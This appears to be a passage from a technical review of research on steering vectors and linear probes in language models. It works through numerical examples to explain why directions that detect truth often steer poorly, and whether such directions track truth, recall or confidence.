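b is the starting preference, a is the steering strength, and k is how far each unit of strength moves L, which corresponds to Tan and colleagues' slope. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is the weight of this evidence, and c is an exponent below 1, so each extra example adds less than the one before. The effects of steering and examples add in log-odds. Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds, because √36 = 6. If steering adds 2 to L, the model needs only 16. A steering strength tuned on prompts with solved examples may therefore be too weak for the same questions without examples.

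Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to Llama 3.1 8B on five persona datasets. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. They found similar patterns in a Qwen and a Gemma model and on a sentiment task with swapped labels, but did not test factual recall.

The same shift in log-odds changes some probabilities more than others. Adding 1 to the log-odds L multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A right answer with a probability of 45% has odds of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. The shift raises its odds to 2.22 and its probability to 2.22/3.22, or 69%.

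| Right answer before steering | After a shift of +1 | Does the model's choice between two options change? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | No |
| 20% | 40% | No |
| 45% | 69% | Yes |
| 90% | 96% | No |

Raising L by 1 corrects only those questions where the right answer's probability starts between 27% and 50%. Suppose a dataset of 100 questions contains 60 that the model already answers correctly, 30 where the right answer has a probability of 45%, and 10 where it has 5%. Steering raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. In a dataset of 100 rare facts, with 20 answered correctly and 80 at 5%, accuracy stays at 20%, even though the same vector raises L by exactly 1 on every question in both datasets. When there are many possible answers, the model can choose the right one at a probability below 50%, but that answer must still become more probable than the model's current top choice.

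Ying and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.05 on SimpleQA. With two options, a gain of that size would correct the model's choice only if the right answer's probability started between 48.8% and 50%.

Assuming a constant shift probably overstates the effect of steering on rare facts. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, but Tan and colleagues found that the slope differs greatly from question to question. Ying and colleagues found the smallest shifts on the questions where the model most favoured the wrong answer. A dataset of rare facts may therefore have both fewer near-ties between right and wrong answers and a smaller shift.

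### A strength and layer tuned on one dataset

Stronger steering doesn't always help. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified language model that the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls as steering gets stronger in one direction. The strength at which it peaks depends on the context. They also observed non-monotonic effects in real language models, but their theory isn't specifically about facts.

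In the simplified model, each token's score changes by a fixed amount per unit of strength, so the token with the largest change eventually wins. Take a wrong answer with a score of 2 that steering doesn't change, and a right answer that starts at 0 and gains 2 per unit. A stock phrase, such as the beginning of a correction, gains 3 per unit. It starts at −4 on the first question and at −1 on the second. The right answer then has these probabilities:

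| Steering strength | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 49% | 33% |
| 2 | 79% | 26% |
| 5 | 27% | 2% |

Someone who tuned the strength on questions like the first might choose 2, which is higher than the best value for the second. This is one reason to set the strength separately for each prompt. *IDEEA* and COBRAS adapt steering to the input, and *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) proposes drawing the strength from a distribution that depends on how similar the prompt is to the steering vector.

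The steering strength needed to change a model's behavior can lie far outside the model's normal range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested a Gemma model on 400 questions about unfamiliar cities, films, players and songs while setting the value of one internal feature associated with unknown names. The model declined to answer 37.0% of the questions without steering and 38.5% with the feature at a high but natural value, a difference of six questions. It declined 49.0% at the strength used in earlier published work, which was nearly four times the largest value the feature reached on these questions without steering. The test measured abstention, so it doesn't show whether similar steering would help the model recall facts.

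In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks, including a simple form of recall, naming a country's capital, in a study of up to 36 models. With the original settings, the vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Tuning the strength and the number of attention heads raised this to 52%, which is optimistic because they took the best result on the test words themselves. Poor settings therefore explain many of the failures, but nearly half of the combinations still fell short of 90% after tuning.

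The choice of layer can also matter. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer for function vectors varied widely between models and tasks. But for contrastive activation addition, which steers with a mean-difference vector, Tan and colleagues found nearly the same best layer for many datasets, including almost all of the hardest to steer. So a badly chosen layer is less likely to explain why a mean-difference vector fails on a new dataset within the same model.

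### Facts that the weights do not hold

A fixed steering vector adds the same numbers to the hidden state for every question. A thousand obscure books have mostly different authors, so the same vector can't point to the right one each time. The information that identifies each author has to come from the question and the model's weights. Steering can change how the model uses that information, for example by making it less likely to repeat a misconception, but it can't supply missing information.

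Bigelow and colleagues make the same point about concepts, arguing that if a model doesn't represent a concept at all, no amount of steering will change its belief in it. For facts, the argument rests mainly on how steering works, and it doesn't apply to a vector computed separately for each question from the right answer. Such a vector can carry information about the answer, but computing it requires already knowing the answer.

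Steering may fail even when the vector is built from the right answer. *Fusion Steering* (2025) describes a method that builds a vector for each prompt from the model's activations on the right answer and a long explanation. In one example about the artist El Anatsui, the right answer was Harvard University, which was not among the model's candidate answers. Steering all layers changed the answer to MIT, another plausible university, and added relevant detail about the artist's work. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, or whether Harvard was missing from the weights or just hard to retrieve.

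### Checks that separate the causes

Accuracy before and after steering can't distinguish these explanations. The following checks can, if researchers run them on both the old dataset and the new one:

1. **Change the format and keep the facts.** Ask the original questions as free-text questions, or turn the new ones into multiple choice. If the gain disappears when only the format changes, the vector depends on the format.
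2. **Record L for every question.** If L rises equally on both datasets but accuracy rises on only one, the datasets probably differ in how many near-ties they contain. If the average rise is smaller on the new dataset, the share of questions with a negative slope shows whether opposite effects are cancelling out.
3. **Train a vector on the new dataset.** If it works on held-out questions where the transferred vector fails at every strength, the transferred vector has the wrong direction. If neither works, low agreement between the new training pairs would suggest that no single direction fits them.
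4. **Try a range of strengths.** If another strength restores the gain, the direction was adequate and the original strength was not. Refusals need a separate count, because TruthfulQA treats them as truthful.
5. **Sample many answers without steering.** If the right answer never appears, the model may not know the fact. An answer with a 1% chance per sample needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A right answer that does appear counts as evidence of knowledge only if it is more frequent than guessing would make it, which is hard to establish for questions with few plausible answers.

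## Why is the direction that reads truth best often a poor one for steering?

A direction that separates true from false examples with as little overlap as possible often steers poorly, even on the dataset it came from, because steering depends on how much a push along the direction changes what the later layers compute. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, for example, the mean-difference direction usually had more effect than the logistic regression direction, although the two classified the sentences about equally well. The evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, nearly all with open weights.

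### A reliable cue can be a small part of the difference

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. On average, states for true statements exceed those for false ones by 1 in the first dimension and by 3 in the second. Within each class, the two dimensions are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The second dimension therefore contains most of the difference between the classes and nearly all of the noise.

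The mean difference is (1, 3). The linear discriminant divides each component by the variance in that dimension, which gives (1/1, 3/100) = (1, 0.03), so it gives the second dimension almost no weight. As before, let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. Then AUROC = Φ(s/√2).

| Direction | Gap | Standard deviation | s | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
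| Discriminant (1, 0.03) | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Mean difference (1, 3) | 10 | 30.0 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The cosine between the two directions is 0.34. To turn the average false state into the average true one, we must add (1, 3), which has a length of about 3.2. A push of the same length along the discriminant is about (3.2, 0.1), which overshoots in the first dimension and covers about 3% of the needed distance in the second.

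How much this matters depends on which dimensions the later layers use. The next table gives the effect of a push of length 1 under three assumptions.

| The later layers respond to | Discriminant | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| the first dimension only | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| the second dimension only | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| both equally | 1.03 | 1.26 |

If the model used only the first dimension, the discriminant would steer better. So the statistics explain how an excellent probe can steer poorly, but they don't guarantee that it will.

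### A probe's weights are not the pattern it detects

Brain researchers met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a cognitive function originates. The weights of a linear classifier don't answer that question. For a probe w and hidden states with covariance Σ_h, the pattern that the probe detects is proportional to

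Σ_h·w.

For the linear discriminant, this pattern is the mean difference, up to a scale factor. In the example, multiplying each component of the discriminant by the variance along that axis gives (1·1, 100·0.03) = (1, 3).

A probe can put weight on a dimension that has no information about truth. Suppose the first dimension contains a truth signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second value from the first cancels the noise. But true and false states differ only along (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second value, which might affect something unrelated. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts classifier weights into patterns because a classifier can put weight on brain regions with no relevant signal.

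### Testing the directions in between

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested whether language models show the same split. Earlier comparisons had mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. They instead varied λ in their discriminant formula, (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), to get a series of directions between the two. Applied to the two-dimensional example, the formula gives these directions:

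| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.03) | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 10 | (1, 0.3) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 100 | (1, 1.5) | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| very large | (1, 3) | 0.59 | 1.00 |

They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with 13 values of λ plus the mean difference itself. They computed the truthfulness directions from 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other 409. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each direction served as both a probe and a steering vector.

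They compared how the directions affected the truth margin (the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer) when their side effects on 200 neutral sentences were equal.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference. These are the results for truthfulness:

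| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best probe | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| Its steering effect, relative to the mean difference | 21% | 25% | 64% |
| Change in margin from the mean difference | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

In Gemma, the most striking case, the mean-difference direction was nearly useless as a probe (AUROC 0.60), but it steered more strongly than the direction with an AUROC of 0.968.

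The geometry of the two-dimensional example explains much of this. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the answer, a direction's relative effect is its cosine with the mean difference multiplied by how much harder the model can be pushed along it for the same side effect. The best probes had low cosines (0.25 to 0.46), and the model could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them. For truthfulness, this predicts relative effects of 38% in Llama and 33% in both Qwen and Gemma. The prediction is roughly right for Qwen, too high for Llama and much too low for Gemma, whose mean difference includes a large component that is useful neither for detecting truth nor for steering.

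The effects are modest. Changing the margin by 0.33 to 0.60 multiplies the odds of the true answer against its strongest rival by about 1.4 to 1.8, which often leaves the model's answer unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker didn't measure accuracy.

For sentiment, when the probe and the steering both used the steering prompt, the direction at the λ where probes generally did best steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference. In an earlier comparison, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. There, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and the best direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. With the same prompt for both, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

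### How stable is the split?

Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The original steering prompt included an instruction to read questions literally and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. Without this instruction, and with a small change in layout, the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. One of the best probe directions then steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, but how much weaker steering is with a probe direction clearly depends on the prompt.

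Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although in four of those 59 the ranges of near-best directions for probing and steering overlapped. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all.

Some late layers support good probes but almost no truth steering. At layer 28 of Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.937, but steering with the mean difference moved the margin by only 0.011, compared with 0.455 at layer 10. The permitted side effect was set separately for each layer, so the two shifts aren't strictly comparable. Steering can still work as late as layer 28, since steering sentiment there had one of its largest effects.

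The mean difference isn't always the best steering vector either. In two upper layers of Qwen, an in-between direction moved the truth margin more than twice as far, though both effects were small. An in-between direction also clearly outperformed the mean difference in Llama and Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the hidden state instead of adding a vector. That comparison was biased towards the in-between directions, because the rotation method applied them more strongly to the test questions than to the neutral sentences used to match side effects.

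*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes predicting which concepts a mean difference can steer by checking whether the model's own output matrix can already decode the concept from the hidden state. Among the 24 concepts, continents scored high on this measure (0.70), and steering raised the probability of the target by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

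But this can't be a general requirement. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy even though the output matrix turned them into incoherent words. They worked in early layers, at least 20 layers before the answer became readable, which suggests that they start a computation instead of encoding its result.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

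The two roles also require different calculations when researchers move a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts. If M maps states of model A to states of model B, and N maps B's states back to A's, then

- a steering vector v in A becomes M·v in B, because it is a change in the hidden state;
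- a probe w in A becomes Nᵀ·w in B, because it has to give B's states the scores that A's probe would give their counterparts.

Suppose B stores the same two values as A but makes the second ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 3) becomes (1, 30), because the same change is ten times as large in B. The probe (1, 0.03) becomes (1, 0.003), because each unit of B's second value means a tenth as much. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for steering vectors to move truthfulness probes into Gemma, the probes kept only about 10% of their above-chance performance.

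With the correct rules, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference. The percentage was lower for steering than for probing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

Part of this gap arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe can lose a lot of separation without losing much of its score. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred one loses a third of s, its AUROC is still about 0.90, which is 84% of the above-chance performance. When measured by s, probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and did better than steering in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

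The maps fitted the TruthfulQA and Yelp texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. The 12 cases come from only three models and aren't independent, and nine of them were inconclusive under criteria set in advance. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference as a tendency.

A transferred vector can also steer a model without resembling the model's own vector. Two mean-difference vectors for sentiment, transferred into Gemma, had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean-difference vector, yet steered about 70% as strongly as it did.

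### Seven directions that did not raise success

A probe can predict that an answer will be wrong even if steering along the probe's direction doesn't correct it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On synthetic logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Much of this predictive power may come from differences in question difficulty. But on a second set of questions, the probe scored a correct answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time.

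Kirin then tried to raise the model's success rate with seven kinds of steering direction:

1. the weights of a probe;
2. the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers;
3. the probe direction, rescaled to give a larger push;
4. the gradient of a probe's score;
5. the output of a small network derived from a classifier;
6. the output of a network trained to make the correct answer more probable;
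7. the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning to raise the reward.

The model's outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently raised success on new questions. The last one increased the reward during training. On 12 held-out tasks with four samples each, steering with it produced 23 correct answers out of 48 (47.9%), compared with 22 (45.8%) for a random direction and 21 (43.8%) without steering.

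These trials are too small to rule out a useful effect. The first three directions had only six tasks per setting, and the unscaled pushes changed each dimension by only about 0.0003 on average. The directions also came from older probes, not the one that read the first 48 tokens. The trials don't show that the mean difference steers better than the probe, since both failed, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine of 0.10).

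Kirin's tentative explanation is that nothing in training connected these directions to success. A short attempt to train such a connection gave no clear benefit. The probe was still useful without steering. With the probe applied at the final-answer line, accepting only the 70% of answers it rated highest gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when ranking by simpler features such as length and confidence.

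*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for errors on medical questions. It also cites work on tool-using agents in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 but the model still failed to act.

### When a probe direction does steer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found probe directions that reliably changed models' answers. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, sports, social norms and logic. The models reasoned in writing before answering. A probe on the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic, where written reasoning tended to help the models most.

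Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction at every later token. This flipped more answers than adding random perpendicular vectors of the same length, especially in the larger models. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion.

This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker, because Cox and colleagues used mean-difference probes. They didn't test a discriminant or logistic regression, so their result doesn't show that any accurate probe will steer. Their target was also easier than Kirin's, because a single vector can push every answer towards "yes", whereas raising the success rate requires "yes" on some questions and "no" on others.

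The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so part of its effect may have come from making the word "yes" or "no" more likely rather than from changing an earlier decision. The method failed on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. On anachronisms, the probe for this model had an AUROC above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than steering in a random direction did. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model's final answer depends more on its written reasoning than on its initial leaning.

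### Reading and steering need separate transfer tests

If a probe and a steering vector rely on different things, a change of dataset can make one fail without affecting the other. In the two-dimensional example, the variance of the first dimension might rise from 1 to 25 in a new dataset, perhaps because that dimension also reflects answer length. If the difference between the class means is still (1, 3), the old discriminant's AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.56, while that of the mean difference stays at 0.59. Adding either vector still moves the hidden state by the same amount, so steering could work as well as before.

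A probe can also transfer to a new dataset when a steering vector doesn't. The probe depends only on the hidden states at one layer and token, but the steering vector's effect also depends on how every later layer responds. If the new dataset requires written answers instead of a choice between options, true and false states could remain just as separate while adding the vector has a different effect. In a mild example, the change in Gemma's prompt cut the effect of the mean difference by two-thirds but left the best probe's AUROC at 0.968.

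Researchers sometimes build separate directions for reading and steering. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. It also constructs directions by contrastive activation addition and direct optimisation, because the probe's direction may not be the best one for steering.

Transfer tests also need to evaluate reading and steering separately. For reading, the transferred probe should be compared with one trained on the new questions. For steering, the transferred vector should be compared with one trained on the new questions, with both set to produce equal side effects. Those side effects should include changes on the new questions, since two steering interventions that disturb neutral sentences equally can disturb a task by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested their truth directions only on TruthfulQA,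 so the best λ for reading or steering on other facts is still unknown.

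## Do these directions track truth, recall or confidence?

A direction that transfers between sets of factual questions may reflect recall (whether the model is recalling something about the subject) or confidence (how strongly it favours its answer) rather than truth. Both correlate with correctness on most factual datasets, so a probe that detects either one can transfer well. Most of the evidence suggests that these directions track recall and confidence, although a few tests find a weak signal of correctness that neither clearly explains. Nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

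Three completions show where truth and recall come apart:

| Prompt | Model's answer | Is it true? | Does it depend on a learned association with the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the city of | Honolulu | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama was born in the city of | Chicago | No | Yes |
| Brenda Johnston was born in the city of | Portland | No | No |

Probes for truth and recall would both separate Honolulu from Portland as Obama's birthplace. Their results would differ only for Chicago, which a model may give as the answer because Obama's name so often appears near it.

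### Wrong answers that come from recall

Cheang and colleagues tested how well detectors handle errors like the Chicago one. They turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 prompts and had LLaMA-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model complete them. They then sorted the answers in four steps:

1. Compare the answer with the reference answer. If it matches, count it as correct.
2. For each wrong answer, run the prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that information about Obama, say, can't reach the end of the prompt.
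3. Measure how much this changes the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
4. Call the error "associated" if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The cut-off is fairly strict, since some correct answers must fall below their own average, so an "unassociated" error can still depend somewhat on the subject.

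Blocking attention interrupts the second of the three steps of recall, so associated errors depend on that step by definition. Cheang and colleagues therefore also tested the other two steps. Corrupting the hidden states over the subject, or those at the last token, had a similar effect on associated errors and correct answers, and a smaller effect on unassociated errors. At layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors were also more similar to one another (average cosine of about 0.5) than those of correct answers or associated errors (about 0.2 for each). When the hidden state contains little information about the subject, it seems to reflect mainly the wording of the prompt.

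They then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on the same kind. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
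| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A predictor that used page views and none of the model's internals scored 0.87 on LLaMA's unassociated errors. Much of what the probes detect in these errors could therefore be that the subject is obscure.

Fine-tuning the model ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts on which it had made one kind of error, either associated or unassociated, while keeping its answers to 1,000 prompts it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones, but it refused associated errors (28%) about as often as prompts it used to answer correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors raised refusals of new associated errors to only 33%.

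### How the mix of errors changes a probe's score

If a probe detects one kind of error much better than the other, its AUROC depends on how common each kind is in the test set. Let p be the share of errors that are associated. A randomly chosen error is then associated with probability p, so

AUROC = p·A₁ + (1 − p)·A₂,

where A₁ is the AUROC on associated errors and A₂ the AUROC on unassociated ones.

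This example uses 0.69 and 0.93, the scores for the last token in LLaMA. Cheang and colleagues divided their subjects into three groups by page views, which gives realistic values of p for obscure and popular subjects. The last row is invented.

| Test questions | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | p | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 0.93 |
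| Most viewed subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Questions chosen to mislead | 50% | 40% | 10% | 80% | 0.74 |

Moving from obscure subjects to popular ones lowers the AUROC by 0.07, so the probe retains 84% of its signal, even though it detects each kind of error as well as before. A set of misleading questions would lower the AUROC much further. These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.69 and 0.93 behind them come from two separately trained probes. When the training data mixed both kinds of error, detection of unassociated errors fell to about 0.8.

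The calculation also predicts that probes do better on rare entities, where nearly all errors are unassociated. But Bhandari and colleagues' probes with balanced labels scored lower on PopQA than on TriviaQA in all three models, so the mix of errors can't be the main cause of that drop. The prediction may have failed because the calculation assumes correct answers look the same on both datasets, whereas a correct answer about an obscure author may resemble a guess.

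### Steering toward "unknown"

Sadeghi and Becker sorted errors by how consistently the model repeats them. They asked their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 4,000 PopQA questions and told them that "I don't know" was acceptable. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples. The models declined to answer 57% to 78% of the questions and got 11% to 21% right.

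When none of the six attempts at a question was correct, they called the error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. They then used half of the questions to compute a mean-difference vector between all questions with no correct attempt and those with at least one, and steered with it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points the vector added to the share of questions that the model declined to answer. The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text.

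| Questions, by the model's answer before steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering affected confident errors about as little as it affected correct answers. If the vector represented "this answer is wrong", it should have affected confident errors as well as uncertain ones, so the result fits a vector for low confidence better.

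The labels partly explain this. Questions the model declined to answer made up 82% of the "no correct answer" class in Llama, 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma, so the vector mostly separates questions the model would decline from questions it would get right. Sadeghi and Becker didn't compute a vector from wrong answers alone, which might have behaved differently.

Near-ties between answers are probably another reason. When a model gives a different answer each time, no answer is much more likely than the others, so a little steering can make "I don't know" the most likely reply. With stronger steering, even the random direction changed many more uncertain errors than confident ones.

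Steering rarely recovered the right answer. For each model, between 33 and 71 questions had a wrong main answer but at least one correct sample. Steering with the "unknown" vector corrected 11% of these answers in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma, while steering with a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These differences mean little because the counts are small (3% in Qwen is one question), and there is no evidence that the vector helped the models retrieve facts.

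Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged. In Llama, this cut the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Gemma, it prevented almost none of the loss. The probe distinguished uncertain errors from confident ones no better than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

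Confident errors and associated errors probably overlap. In Cheang and colleagues' data, the model's probabilities were more concentrated for associated errors than for unassociated ones. But neither study classified the same errors both ways, so we don't know how large the overlap is.

### Features for familiar names

Whether a model recognises a name is a simpler signal that could transfer between factual datasets. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

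Their data covered basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they measured how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. They ranked the features by their worst result across the four types and kept the top ones, which favours features that work for every type. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown". They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and those for known names less often.

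These features also affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, and could even decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature led it to invent details about Wilson Brown. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the heads that extract facts, which suggests that it interferes with recall directly. However, the steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* found that steering a similar feature within its natural range barely changed how often a Gemma model declined to answer.

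A feature that tracks whether a name is familiar would transfer well to datasets where most errors are about obscure subjects. But it couldn't distinguish the answer "Honolulu" from the answer "Chicago", because both follow the same familiar name.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors on questions the model does answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". It seems to represent missing information in general, which again is closer to uncertainty than to falsehood.

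### Confidence directions that transfer

Confidence vectors transfer better than most truth vectors tested so far. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, prompted three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate their chance of solving problems from MATH. They paired each problem with 11 instructions designed to produce ratings from very low to very high. The steering vector was the average difference between high-rating and low-rating hidden states for the same problem.

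They then used the vector from MATH on other datasets. This is the average confidence, in percent, that the models stated for TriviaQA questions:

| Model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 24.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.8 | 41.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.7 | 59.2 | 64.3 |

Results on MMLU and TruthfulQA were similar. The absolute numbers should be read with some caution, since Miao and Ungar elsewhere report 48.1% for the unsteered Llama on TriviaQA. The direction of the change is consistent, although the change is small in Qwen.

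The vector comes from comparing ratings of the same problem, so it contains little information about which problems the model can solve. A separate accuracy probe was trained to predict how often the model solves each problem, and in Qwen its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a probe for stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

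Plain cosines can mislead, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and these were about as far apart as random sets. But the relationship changed with the method and the prompt. For directions computed as mean differences, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply. Still, the experiment shows that a vector can shift stated confidence on new facts without tracking accuracy. Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence vector transferred, but not whether the accuracy probe did.

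Confidence also affects whether a model answers at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four answers and an option to abstain. They computed a vector for Gemma 3 27B from 50 questions, half where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and half where the preference was weak. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

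On 500 new questions, the model abstained on 66.5% when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Out of 100 questions, that means:

| Steering | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 20 | 14 | 66 |
| Towards high confidence | 50 | 43 | 7 |

Steering more than doubled the number of right answers, mostly because the model answered questions on which it had previously abstained. The share of its answers that were right fell slightly, which a count of right answers alone would not show.

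Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the other options. This is close to restating the result, since a model that assigns less probability to abstaining will abstain less often. Their other evidence is more informative. In GPT-4o, Gemma and two larger open-weight models, confidence measured before the abstain option was available predicted which questions the model would later decline. In Gemma, a probe for correctness added nothing to two measures of confidence in predicting abstention (AUROC 0.51), but it had little to add because it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (0.59).

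### Assessments made after the answer

A model's stated confidence reflects more than the probability it assigned to its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced stated confidence to the line break after the answer. In Gemma 3 27B, steering there in the middle layers changed the confidence the model later stated, but steering at the token just before the answer did not. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. The same position mattered in TriviaQA, MMLU and a set of mathematics problems.

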